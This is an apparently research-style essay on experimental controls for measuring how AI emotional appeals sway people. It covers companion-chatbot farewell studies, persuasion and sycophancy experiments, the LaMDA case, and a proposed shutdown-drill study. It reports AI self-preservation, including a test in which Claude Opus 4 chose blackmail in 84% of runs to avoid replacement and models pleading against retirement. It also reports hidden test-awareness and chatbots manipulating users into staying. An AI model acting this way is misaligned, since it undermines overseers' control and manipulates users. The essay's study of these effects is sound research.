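A laboratory repeating the 2018 experiment could avoid this by keeping the two original groups and adding a third, in which the robot says only "Please do not switch me off!" The original groups would show whether the effect replicates, and the third would provide the missing measurement of how people respond to a bare request. If the gap between plea and silence shrank from 28 points to 12, as the general record suggests it might, the third group would still help show how much of those 12 points came from simply being asked.

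## Controls in persuasion studies with language models

A laboratory with one robot needs hours of work for every extra control group, whereas researchers can test a chatbot online with thousands of people and give each group a different message. Studies of persuasion by language models are therefore much larger than the switch-off experiments, and some have better controls. But telling a language model to be emotional also changes much else in what it writes, which makes the effect of emotional appeal harder to isolate.

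### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) ran an experiment in which people tried to end a conversation with a chatbot, the closest counterpart to a switch-off experiment. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversation records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

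The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot and then sent a farewell from a fixed list. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two members of the team judged which replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The average of 37.4% excludes Flourish and would be about 31% with it. The phrase "real farewells" appears in the paper's abstract, but no real users took part in the audit.

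The category of "emotional manipulation" was also broad enough to include replies that need not express a feeling. About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressed the user with questions, and 3% continued as if the user had not said goodbye.

The researchers analysed data from 1,161 people in the preregistered main experiment, about 200 per condition. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and was then told to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a fixed reply, either a neutral one or one of five taken from the audit. Participants could then press "End Conversation" or continue for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for extra time, but did not know this in advance.

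| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" (control) | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
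| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five replies kept people longer than the control did. The much-quoted 14-fold increase is in the number of messages after the most effective reply, up from only about one message for every four people.

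The most effective reply promises information and expresses no feeling, and the researchers classify it as playing on the fear of missing out. "I need you", the closest reply in the experiment to a robot's plea, had the smallest effect on all three measures. The difference between these two replies is 56 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 76 (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). The plea also did no better than the mild remark about leaving already. Because replies were assigned at random, these comparisons are as sound as those with the control, and they give little support to the idea that stronger expressions of feeling hold people longer.

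Staying longer also doesn't mean that someone has given in. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each type of reply. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Among people who replied to "I need you", 54.2% did so politely, 20.8% objected and 2.1% showed curiosity. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". An average of 0.93 messages and ten words therefore looks more like a second goodbye than a change of mind. After the promise of "one more thing", everyone who replied was curious.

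To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them afterwards how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the promised information on all three measures. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, as one would expect if people wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment accounted for no measurable part of the effects. For "I need you", the path through curiosity was negative, which suggests that the plea made people less curious and quicker to leave.

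The result for guilt is weak evidence against one emotional route. It comes from a mediation analysis, which can miss a real effect. People rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, and nobody asked whether they had felt sorry for Jessie. The researchers had also doubted that 15 minutes was long enough for guilt to develop.

### What the neutral goodbye leaves open

The control reply, "Goodbye and take care", closes the conversation and gives people nothing to answer. The other replies all give people something to respond to, whether a question, an accusation, a promise of news or a hand on the arm. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of keeping the conversation open. A neutral reply such as "Goodbye. Did the chat run smoothly?" might also have kept people in the chat for half a minute.

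One more control reply of this kind would separate the two. Another, consisting only of "Please stay a little longer," would supply the plain request that the robot experiments also lack. A fair comparison for the promised information would be a reply that gives its news at once, such as "Before you go, the app will be offline tomorrow." If people stayed much longer when Jessie held something back, curiosity would be the likely reason.

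The control is also warm, which could make leaving easier. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues replaced it with "Okay. That's all for now", but the 1,137 participants only read an exchange between an imaginary user and an app. The researchers therefore never used this plainer control to measure how long people stay. Participants who read "I need you" were more inclined to give up the app than those who read the plain reply (70 against 46 on a 100-point scale). The promise of one more thing made no significant difference (43).

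Only Jessie's first reply was scripted. GPT-4 generated the later ones, including "Don't I matter to you at all?" in one conversation. Total time and total messages therefore reflect the whole exchange that followed the scripted reply. A cleaner outcome would be whether the person ended the conversation before writing back, because that would depend on the scripted reply alone.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the earlier conversation. The promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, which shows that an appeal to curiosity works even when people have talked with a chatbot only briefly. The experiment did not include the "I need you" reply, so it did not test whether that reply gains force as people get to know a chatbot.

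People may resist manipulation better when they notice it. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that perceiving manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement. De Freitas also told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation that plays on the fear of missing out. Still, those who read the promise in the imaginary exchange rated it as more manipulative than the plain reply.

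### What other comparisons identify

The choice of control can determine a study's apparent findings, as an experiment on flattering advice shows. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, an ordinary chat with an AI, or a chat with an AI whose system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) also asked it to help the person feel confident about their leaning. The system prompts for the two chats were otherwise the same. Each participant experienced all three conditions on different decisions.

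The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected AI advice to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. Instead, the advice brought their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Added sycophancy significantly weakened this effect, but choices after the more sycophantic chat were not significantly further apart than after no chat.

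A researcher who compared only the two chats would have concluded that sycophancy pushes people towards their first inclination. One who compared only the ordinary chat with no chat would have concluded that a sycophantic AI moderates people, and one who compared only the more sycophantic chat with no chat might have reported no clear effect. Each would have been right, but about a different question. Using the group without a chat as the control measures the effect of consulting the AI, including the information it supplies and the time people spend thinking, while using the ordinary chat as the control measures the effect of the additional instruction.

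A written text is a stricter control than no message, because it also gives people something to consider. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In most comparisons the control group had no persuasive conversation, but some people read a 200-word message written by the same model that others chatted with. The chat changed opinions 41% more than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Persuasive conversations in these studies lasted nine minutes on average, so people may also have seen more arguments in the chat than in the message. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth itself.

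A persuasive control text can also make an AI's effect look small. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The AI had its smallest effects on choices about supplements. This may be partly because the supplement cards, which carried supposed reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

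Comparing an AI with a human partner changes even more variables at once. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Both kinds of partner received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic, and participants knew which they had. Participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they preferred an AI.

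A person and a language model given the same instruction write different replies, which vary in speed, length and fluency as well as in label. Comparing them estimates the effect of replacing one partner with the other, which may be just what someone choosing a support service wants to know. To learn whether people respond to the words or to the belief that a machine wrote them, a researcher would have to vary the two independently, for example by showing the same reply under both labels. The experiment does separate the effect of the partner from that of the participant's preference, which studies that always give people the partner they choose cannot do.

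A conversation on an unrelated subject would control for the time, the novelty and the experience of chatting with an AI. Shi and colleagues used a similar control in a 28-day study with 981 people, which included personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal, so contact with a chatbot does not seem to have been enough to cause the shift.

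| Comparison | Example | What a difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Conlon and Schwardmann | Everything that comes with consulting the AI |
| Unrelated conversation | Nearest case: Shi and colleagues, 28-day study | The subject matter, beyond contact with an AI |
| Static text | Hackenburg and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | Conversation over reading, plus any difference in content |
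| Human partner | Shi and colleagues | The partner's label, words and manner together |
| Different system prompt | Conlon and Schwardmann | Every change in the text that the instruction caused |
| Fixed neutral reply | De Freitas and colleagues | The difference between two particular replies |

None of these contrasts isolates an expressed feeling. Varying the system prompt might seem to come closest, since a researcher only has to add "be emotional" to one of two identical prompts.

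### One instruction, several changes

Suppose a researcher tells a model to ask an operator not to shut it down, and the model writes one plain sentence that mentions unfinished orders. If the researcher also tells it to be emotional, it may write five sentences, say "please" twice, address the operator by name and leave out the orders. Adding two words to the instruction would then have changed the message's length, politeness, directness and information. By assigning the prompts at random, the researcher can tell that the instruction made a difference, but not which of these changes was responsible.

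Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight prompts, each with a different approach to persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying facts. The prompt that asked for facts shifted opinions most, by 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. As a side effect, it also increased the number of checkable claims the models made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation under this prompt and fewer than ten under the others.

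Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If claims cause that increase, a study that prompts a model to be emotional could underestimate or overestimate the effect of emotion itself. If, hypothetically, emotion adds 2 points but the model makes five fewer claims to make room for it, the missing claims would reduce persuasion by 1.5 points and the researcher would measure an effect of only 0.5. If the emotional version instead contained five more claims, the measured effect would be 3.5 points. The 0.3 figure is uncertain as a causal effect because the prompts changed more than the number of claims.

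Conlon and Schwardmann's additional sentence likewise changed several things. It made the AI choose its arguments more selectively, agree more and flatter more, so their experiment identifies the combined effect of these changes.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini with two prompts. Both gave it a hidden goal, but only one included instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue under the manipulative prompt, compared with 8.8% under the other. People's opinions and actions on policy did not differ significantly between the two prompts, but in finance and health the manipulative prompt did better on some measures.

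This null result is less informative than it looks because many people in the milder-prompt condition also encountered manipulation. If each reply were independent, about 37% of five-reply conversations in that condition would contain at least one manipulative cue, compared with 84% of the others. An effect is harder to detect with this difference in exposure than it would be if every conversation in one group contained a cue and none in the other did.

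Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. This does not establish that they backfire, because the appeals were not randomly assigned within conversations. A model may appeal to fear when a person is already resisting, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. The correlations would then be negative even if fear helped to persuade people.

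A model may also fail to produce the emotion a researcher asks for. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, models made arguments more emotional in 94% of cases, but readers saw a different emotion from the intended one in 74%. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase arguments, varying the emotion while keeping the meaning, and likewise found convincingness largely unaffected. When emotion did have an effect, it more often made arguments more convincing than less.

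These two studies come closest to varying only the emotion, and their small effects are a reason to suspect that less controlled comparisons overstate the effect of emotion. However, they tested arguments about topics such as diet or politics, and readers had no decision to make. Making such an argument more vivid is different from having a machine tell readers it is afraid for itself.

### Making generated messages comparable

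The simplest remedy is a fixed script. De Freitas and colleagues gave everyone in a condition the same first reply, so anyone can see exactly what differed between conditions. But with only one sentence per condition, a result may be due to that particular sentence rather than the kind of message it represents. For example, "I exist solely for you" sounds melodramatic, and a quieter expression of need might have worked better.

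Recruiting more people does not help with this. Suppose messages of the same kind vary in how many people they stop, with a standard deviation of *m* percentage points. Let *k* be the number of messages in each condition, *n* the number of people in each, and *s* the standard deviation of a single person's choice. If each person sees one message, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is roughly:

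√(2m²/k + 2s²/n)

If *m* is 5 points, *s* is 46 (which fits a choice that about 30% of people make) and each condition has 1,000 people, the standard error is about 7.4 points with one message per condition and 2.5 with 25. With one message per condition, it cannot fall below 7.1, however many people take part. Researchers should therefore sample many messages per condition and treat both messages and people as sources of chance variation in the analysis. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* followed the first part of this advice, with 200 original arguments and four emotional versions of each.

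Generated messages also need ratings from people who do not know which condition they come from. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) studied emotion that users expressed to ChatGPT, rather than the reverse, but the same checks apply here. Four raters judged ChatGPT's answers without knowing the hypotheses or the condition, and the researchers tested whether the answers differed in length. For messages to an operator, raters could score politeness, directness and perceived emotion, and count the claims.

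Language models can do much of this rating if people check a sample, as in the studies by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Akbulut and colleagues. The best time to rate messages is before the experiment, when the researcher can still discard or rewrite them until the two sets match. Correcting for the number of claims afterwards is riskier in a live conversation, because that number depends partly on what the participant said. Conlon and Schwardmann dealt with this by also rating the AI's answers to 60 standard opening messages, which no participant could influence.

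Editing one sentence gives tighter control than generating two whole messages. The model writes one message, and the researcher changes only the sentence that expresses the feeling. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing models instead of people. It compares a user who states the facts in one message, a user who spreads the same facts over several, and a user who does the same while expressing distress. The last two differ in expressed emotion but not in the number of turns, so the number of turns cannot explain a difference between their results. The added distress also makes the text longer, which a neutral remark of equal length in the other version would correct.

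In a live chat, a researcher could insert the edited sentence at a set point and immediately ask the person for their decision. If the conversation continues, the model will respond to whatever the person says about the sentence, and the two versions of the chat will then differ in more than that sentence.

Researchers should report the exact version of the model, its settings and the full prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gap than that between their best prompt and the basic one. Another laboratory that knew only that the model was "GPT-4o" would not know which result to expect. Because companies withdraw old versions, researchers should also publish the messages where privacy allows, so that others can still show the same words to new participants.

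## From laboratory participants to operators

Online experiments can measure precisely how well a message works on online volunteers. The result applies to operators only if whatever makes the message work is about as common and as strong among them.

Suppose that adding fear to a request keeps another 12% of people from switching a machine off if they think it might feel something, but only another 2% if they don't. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If half of the students in an experiment think it might feel, the average effect is:

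0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 points

If only a tenth of operators think so, the effect is:

0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 points

A researcher could make this correction by asking both groups what they believe, without running the experiment on operators. The correction assumes that an operator who thinks the machine might have feelings reacts like a student who thinks so. It also works only for characteristics that vary among the students. None of the students who met a pleading robot had to follow a company shutdown rule or write an incident report, so their results can't show how either requirement would change the effect.

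### How the job changes the appeal

Some features of an operator's job should make a system's expressions of feeling less effective. A shutdown rule settles in advance whether to switch the system off, which participants in the 2018 experiment had to decide alone, and laboratory participants have mostly followed firm orders. Colleagues should help, because someone who has not read the system's message can judge the fault without feeling sorry for the system. Knowing how the system works should also help, at least if people give in because they believe it can feel. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers were more doubtful than the public that current AI has any subjective experience.

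Accountability should make operators less responsive to an AI's emotional appeals and more responsive to its warnings, because an operator who must explain her decision to a manager needs a reason she can defend. In an incident log, the AI's report that it might not restart would justify her decision better than its statement that it was afraid.

Real consequences have a similar effect. In the Debrecen experiment, 73 of the 106 students received 3,000 forints for taking part, whatever they did, and the rest received nothing. The warehouse employee may have to answer for hundreds of duplicate orders if she leaves a faulty agent running, which should make her less willing to give in when it expresses fear. She may also have to answer for a ruined delivery if she stops the agent at the wrong moment, so she has more reason than a student to take a warning seriously.

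The effect of training depends on what it covers. Surprise seems to explain much of the hesitation in Debrecen, and a pleading message will not surprise an operator who has seen several in drills. Training that covers only the control panel would not reduce that surprise, though it could make the operator less worried about breaking something.

An operator who has used a system for a year may have grown fond of it, which could make its emotional appeals more effective, or she may have read the same plea so often that she no longer notices it. The laboratory studies provide little evidence about either effect, because most participants had used the system for 15 minutes at most.

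If these guesses are right, laboratory results overstate the effect of expressed fear on operators and understate the effect of a warning.

### An engineer and a chatbot

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly concluded in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, had several of these protections. Google had asked him to find out whether its AI showed prejudice, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He questioned a language model called LaMDA about religion and kept talking with it out of personal interest, "and then one day it told me it had a soul." After he published a transcript, Google put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policies, and by the end of July it had fired him, as Prater reported in *Google's AI chatbot* (2022).

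In the transcript *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), LaMDA describes "a very deep fear of being turned off", which it says would be "exactly like death". Lemoine later promises to do everything he can to make sure that others treat it well. The order of events suggests that this emotional appeal did not persuade him, because he seems to have made up his mind already. Near the start, long before any mention of fear, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and says that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person.

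LaMDA also made its statement about fear in response to a leading question, "What sorts of things are you afraid of?" Lemoine had edited some of his own questions for the published version. In interviews he gave religious reasons for his view, so the talk of a soul may have influenced him more than the talk of fear.

According to Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lemoine also said that LaMDA had asked him to find it an attorney and that he had introduced it to one. By then he believed the system was sentient and had heard it express fear, so the case mixes the same factors as the robot experiments, without a control group.

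The case shows that technical knowledge and sceptical colleagues don't always protect people. In the transcript, Lemoine explains to LaMDA that it is largely a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody knows how to find feelings among them. He told reporters that a Google vice president had laughed at him, but neither this nor his knowledge of the system changed his mind.

We can't tell from Lemoine's case how common it is to conclude that an AI is sentient. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. That suggests a rate far below the 17% of Americans who think some AI is sentient. But Google had an interest in saying so, and employees who agreed with Lemoine had good reason to keep quiet. Lemoine also never had to decide whether to switch LaMDA off, so we don't know whether he would have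 refused.

### Appeals in developers' tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a scenario in which the model learns that another system will replace it. The model strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, "such as emailing pleas to key decisionmakers". To provoke worse behaviour, the testers left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values. The 84% figure doesn't show how often the model would plead if it could.

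These tests show that a language model may plead in writing with the people who decide its future. Many operators deal with such systems in writing too. The tests can't show whether the pleas would work, because the decision-makers were fictional. An emailed plea can be an argument, an emotional appeal or both.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic ran an automated search through 414 transcripts from a broader set of simulated conversations and found five possible signs of this. But a search for remarks about being tested may miss a good deal. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so.

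According to the same post, that model's 2026 system card reports that the model favoured having input into its own training and deployment when asked structured questions. Such answers may only reflect training data about how an AI should talk, as the post acknowledges. A stated preference is also weaker than an appeal, because the model was answering a question, not asking anyone to act.

How often operators receive emotional messages probably depends on the model. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay written on behalf of the research lab Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to being retired and newer models express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. A simpler possibility is that the developer trained them to talk about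 retirement differently. Either way, a study based on an older model's pleas could overstate how often operators of a newer model will encounter such pleas.

### People with training

The cadets in the experiments by Haring and colleagues had at least been through a boot camp and initial military training. They followed the robot coaches for about as long as the civilians did, but they followed the human coach for longer. Military training may have made the cadets more obedient to people without making them more obedient to machines. The researchers did not formally compare the two groups, because the experiments differed in other ways, including who the human coach was.

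The cadets are weak stand-ins for operators. They had learned to follow orders, not to supervise automated systems, and their average age was 19.

People who supervise automated systems have a better-known weakness called automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on what a system reports. The European Union's rule on human oversight is meant to keep overseers aware of it. That awareness should help an operator question a claim like "I may not start up again", but she could distrust everything the system reports and still feel sorry for it. Researchers studying whether warnings help should therefore test a warning about false claims separately from one about emotional language. None of the switch-off experiments tested either kind of warning or any form of training.

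*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports the experiment closest to an operator's situation. Its 22 participants each did eight tasks alone on websites with deceptive designs, and eight more while overseeing an AI agent, named Operator, that used the websites for them. They were lay people recruited through social media and word of mouth, and they worked with fictional personal information. The attempts at manipulation came from the websites, not from pleas by the agent.

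Researchers have begun to study people who supervise AI at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a study of how software developers oversee the agents they use, and another that compares strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. But none of the experiments on pleas tested people who supervise AI systems for a living, and such an experiment may not exist yet.

### When the objection is justified

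A laboratory participant who leaves a toy robot on when nothing is at stake may be showing harmless kindness, but an operator who breaks a shutdown rule by leaving a malfunctioning agent on is making a mistake, unless the agent's objection is correct. A study of operators therefore needs a right answer in every scenario, consequences for getting it wrong, and some scenarios in which the agent has good grounds to object.

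Tests of models can ignore whether an objection is justified, but an operator has to know whether a model's warning is true. For example, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* instructs the judge to classify only the model's stance towards its own shutdown, so a true warning offered as a reason for delay would count as resistance.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what an operator study needs. In response to prompts that refer to performance results, a deployed model advises whether managers should retire it, so a reader can compare the advice with the results. The questions are also worded in both directions (for example, "Should we make this switch?" and "Should we fight to retain it?"), which guards against a model's tendency to say yes. Researchers could likewise give operators a log that anyone could use to check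 whether the system's objection is true.

Experiments can use money to give participants a stake in their decisions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people earned a dollar each time they chose the best option, while a persuader tried to steer them towards another. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the people making decisions also received feedback, as an operator eventually would at work.

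The researcher can then measure two rates: how often operators pause for a justified objection (*h*), and how often they pause for an unjustified one (*u*). Pausing here means delaying the shutdown until a colleague has checked. Let *q* be the share of objections that are justified. If ignoring a justified objection costs €20,000 and pausing for an unjustified one costs €1,000, the average cost per objection is:

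q × (1 − h) × 20,000 + (1 − q) × u × 1,000

With invented rates, the results might look like this:

| Operators | Pause if justified | Pause if unjustified | Cost if 1 in 10 is justified | Cost if 1 in 100 is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a neutral reason | 70% | 20% | €780 | €258 |
| Read an expression of fear | 80% | 40% | €760 | €436 |
| Read the fear after a warning about emotional messages | 55% | 15% | €1,035 | €239 |
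| Ignore every objection | 0% | 0% | €2,000 | €200 |
| Pause for every objection | 100% | 100% | €900 | €990 |

A researcher who counted only completed shutdowns would give the best score to operators who ignore every objection. These operators have the lowest costs if one objection in 100 is justified, but by far the highest if one in ten is. The warning about emotional messages makes operators more reluctant to pause, but no better at telling justified objections from unjustified ones. It cuts pauses for unjustified objections from 40% to 15%, and pauses for justified ones by the same 25 percentage points. A researcher who tested only unjustified objections would therefore count the warning as a success.

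Expressed fear isn't always harmful in this example either. When one objection in ten is justified, the fearful message costs slightly less than the neutral one because it prevents a few expensive mistakes. So a company needs to estimate how often its systems object for good reason before deciding how firmly to train people to resist.

### Deceiving people about a machine's suffering

Experiments in which a machine pleads not to be switched off usually deceive participants. The machine's expressions of fear are scripted, and a hidden person often controls it. Participants who switch it off may feel that they have hurt something, while those who leave it on may feel foolish when they learn about the deception.

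Researchers normally seek approval from an ethics committee, obtain consent and explain what was false in a debriefing. Őrsi and colleagues had approval from a Hungarian committee for psychological research. They considerately reassured undecided students, but this removed a reason for hesitating that the experiment might have measured. Haring and colleagues showed people made-up scores, promised a test that did not exist and secretly watched them through a webcam. In the debriefing, they revealed the monitoring and that there was no test.

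Some researchers deceive participants only about whom they are dealing with. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed AI teammates in some groups of students and explained everything at the end. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, participants learned only in the debriefing whether they had faced a human or an AI. Deception about suffering is more serious because the researcher is deliberately trying to arouse pity or guilt.

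Some researchers rule out strong emotional pressure. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), the AI agents that dealt with people had instructions not to manipulate or deceive them, for example by aggressively telling someone that they will deeply regret their choices. A study of emotional appeals can't follow such a rule completely, but one calm sentence such as "I am scared that I will not start up again" would test the explanation just as well as a minute of begging, and would probably upset fewer people.

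The debriefing has to be truthful. A researcher can safely say that a Nao robot playing back a script felt nothing. Some experts doubt that the question of whether language models feel anything is settled, so a researcher using one could say instead that people wrote the message and that the shutdown destroyed nothing.

Operators also return to work after the study. If they learn that a distressed message was a trick, they may dismiss the next real warning as another trick, so the debriefing should take them through a case where the objection was justified. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study their employer supports, and managers should not see individual results.

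One solution is to tell operators in advance that some of the next month's shutdown drills will contain scripted messages, without saying which. Companies already do something similar when they send staff fake phishing emails. The operators could then consent to the deception in general terms. But the warning would make them more suspicious than usual, so the drills would probably understate how well a plea works.

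## A design that can tell the explanations apart

Shutdown drills could test operators in their own jobs, but few companies employ enough operators for a drill to distinguish between several explanations at once. An online study can recruit thousands of people for a similar task, supervising an AI agent under a written shutdown rule with some of their pay at stake.

### The task and the groups

Each participant spends 15 minutes supervising an agent that orders stock for a fictional warehouse. Participants receive the rule "If the agent places the same order twice, stop it." They earn $3 plus a bonus of up to $1, and leaving the agent running after a duplicate order costs them 50 cents of the bonus. Stopping it also carries a small risk. All participants read that one restart in 100 fails and that a failed restart costs the whole bonus. That risk costs one cent on average, so participants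 earn more on average by following the rule.

After ten minutes the agent places a duplicate order. The control panel shows the duplicate at the same moment that a message from the agent appears beside the stop button, so everyone sees the message before deciding whether to stop the agent. The main outcome is whether the agent is still running 60 seconds later.

The agent's message takes one of four forms: an irrelevant remark, a bare request ("Please do not stop me"), the request with a neutral reason ("It is possible that I will not start up again"), or the request with an expression of fear ("I am scared that I will not start up again"). In a briefing before the task, researchers tell each participant either that the agent can feel or that it cannot.

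| Purpose | Messages | Briefings | What else changes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Neutral reason, fear | Both | Nothing | 4 groups of 1,000 |
| Effect of being asked | Remark, bare request | Both | Nothing | 4 groups of 300 |
| Strength of the order | Neutral reason, fear | "Can feel" | An offer ("You may stop it if you like") replaces the rule, or a manager adds "You must stop it now" | 4 groups of 300 |
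| Demand | Neutral reason, fear | "Can feel" | The researchers say they expect people to leave the agent on more often, or less often, than they normally would | 4 groups of 300 |
| Fear of damage | Neutral reason, fear | "Can feel" | A second agent takes over at no cost if a restart fails | 2 groups of 300 |

The software randomly assigns 8,200 people across all 18 groups over the same period, so any two groups are comparable. Most of the smaller groups get only the "can feel" briefing because fear is most likely to have an effect with that briefing.

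After the decision, participants answer questions about it and then supervise a second agent. For half of them, the log confirms this agent's warning. This second task measures how well people tell justified objections from unjustified ones, and it comes too late to affect the main outcome.

### The main comparison

Let C₁ and D₁ be the percentages of people who leave the agent running after the neutral reason and after the fearful message when the briefing says it can feel. Let C₀ and D₀ be the same percentages when the briefing says it cannot. The main estimand, which is the quantity the study sets out to measure, is:

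Δ = (D₁ − C₁) − (D₀ − C₀)

This is the effect of the agent expressing fear rather than giving a neutral reason among people who read that it can feel, minus the same effect among people who read that it cannot.

Unlike the gap between plea and silence that Horstmann and colleagues measured, D₁ − C₁ largely excludes the effects of the request, the warning and the surprise of hearing from the machine, because both messages share them. But the words "I am scared" could arouse pity, make the warning sound more serious or attract attention. Suppose that pity adds 8 points, but only among people who have read that the agent can feel, and that the other two effects together add 3 points under either briefing. D₁ − C₁ is then 11 points and D₀ − C₀ is 3. Their difference, Δ, is 8 points, the part that depends on apparent sentience.

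The subtraction works only if the other influences are equally strong under both briefings. They might not be. For example, participants who are told that the agent cannot feel might think it is lying or faulty when it says it is scared, and stop it sooner, which would lower D₀ and exaggerate Δ. Both briefings should therefore explain, in the same words, that the agent writes in everyday first-person language.

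The briefing could also change other beliefs about the agent, so both versions should specify how much the agent can decide for itself. When Pauketat and colleagues told readers how much their fictional assistant Corion could decide for itself, the description of its feelings no longer had a detectable effect on how harmful AI seemed.

Demand effects could also differ between the briefings. A participant who reads that an agent can feel, and then sees it express fear, may easily guess what the study is about. The groups that receive hints show how far such guesses could influence D₁ − C₁. To bound Δ itself, the researcher would also need to give the same hints under the "cannot feel" briefing.

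The analysis should define Δ in percentage points. The research methods blog Data Colada points out that the sign of an interaction in a logit regression, a common model based on odds, may differ from the sign of its effect on the outcome.

### What different results would mean

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Many more people leave the agent on after a bare request than after a remark, and adding a reason or fear makes little difference | Mere compliance with a request |
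| Fear adds to the neutral reason under the "can feel" briefing but hardly at all under the other | Feeling, through apparent sentience |
| Fear adds about the same amount under both briefings | Feeling through habit, or another effect of the words |
| People often leave the agent on after an offer but hardly ever after a firm order, whichever message they read | Authority, with a weak order leaving room for the message |
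| The hints change decisions a lot, and the lower limit for the effect of fear is zero or below | Demand |
| The neutral reason adds to the bare request, fear adds nothing more, and both messages lose force when a second agent can take over | Fear of damage |

Several of these patterns could appear together. The researcher should then report how much each part adds instead of declaring one explanation the winner.

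If people rated the agent's capacity to feel about the same after both briefings, the third pattern would not be evidence of habit. The authority groups vary only the order people receive and do not test whether people defer to the agent's own rank, so the agent should have no title.

### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided significance threshold of 5%. To compare two percentages p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

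n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

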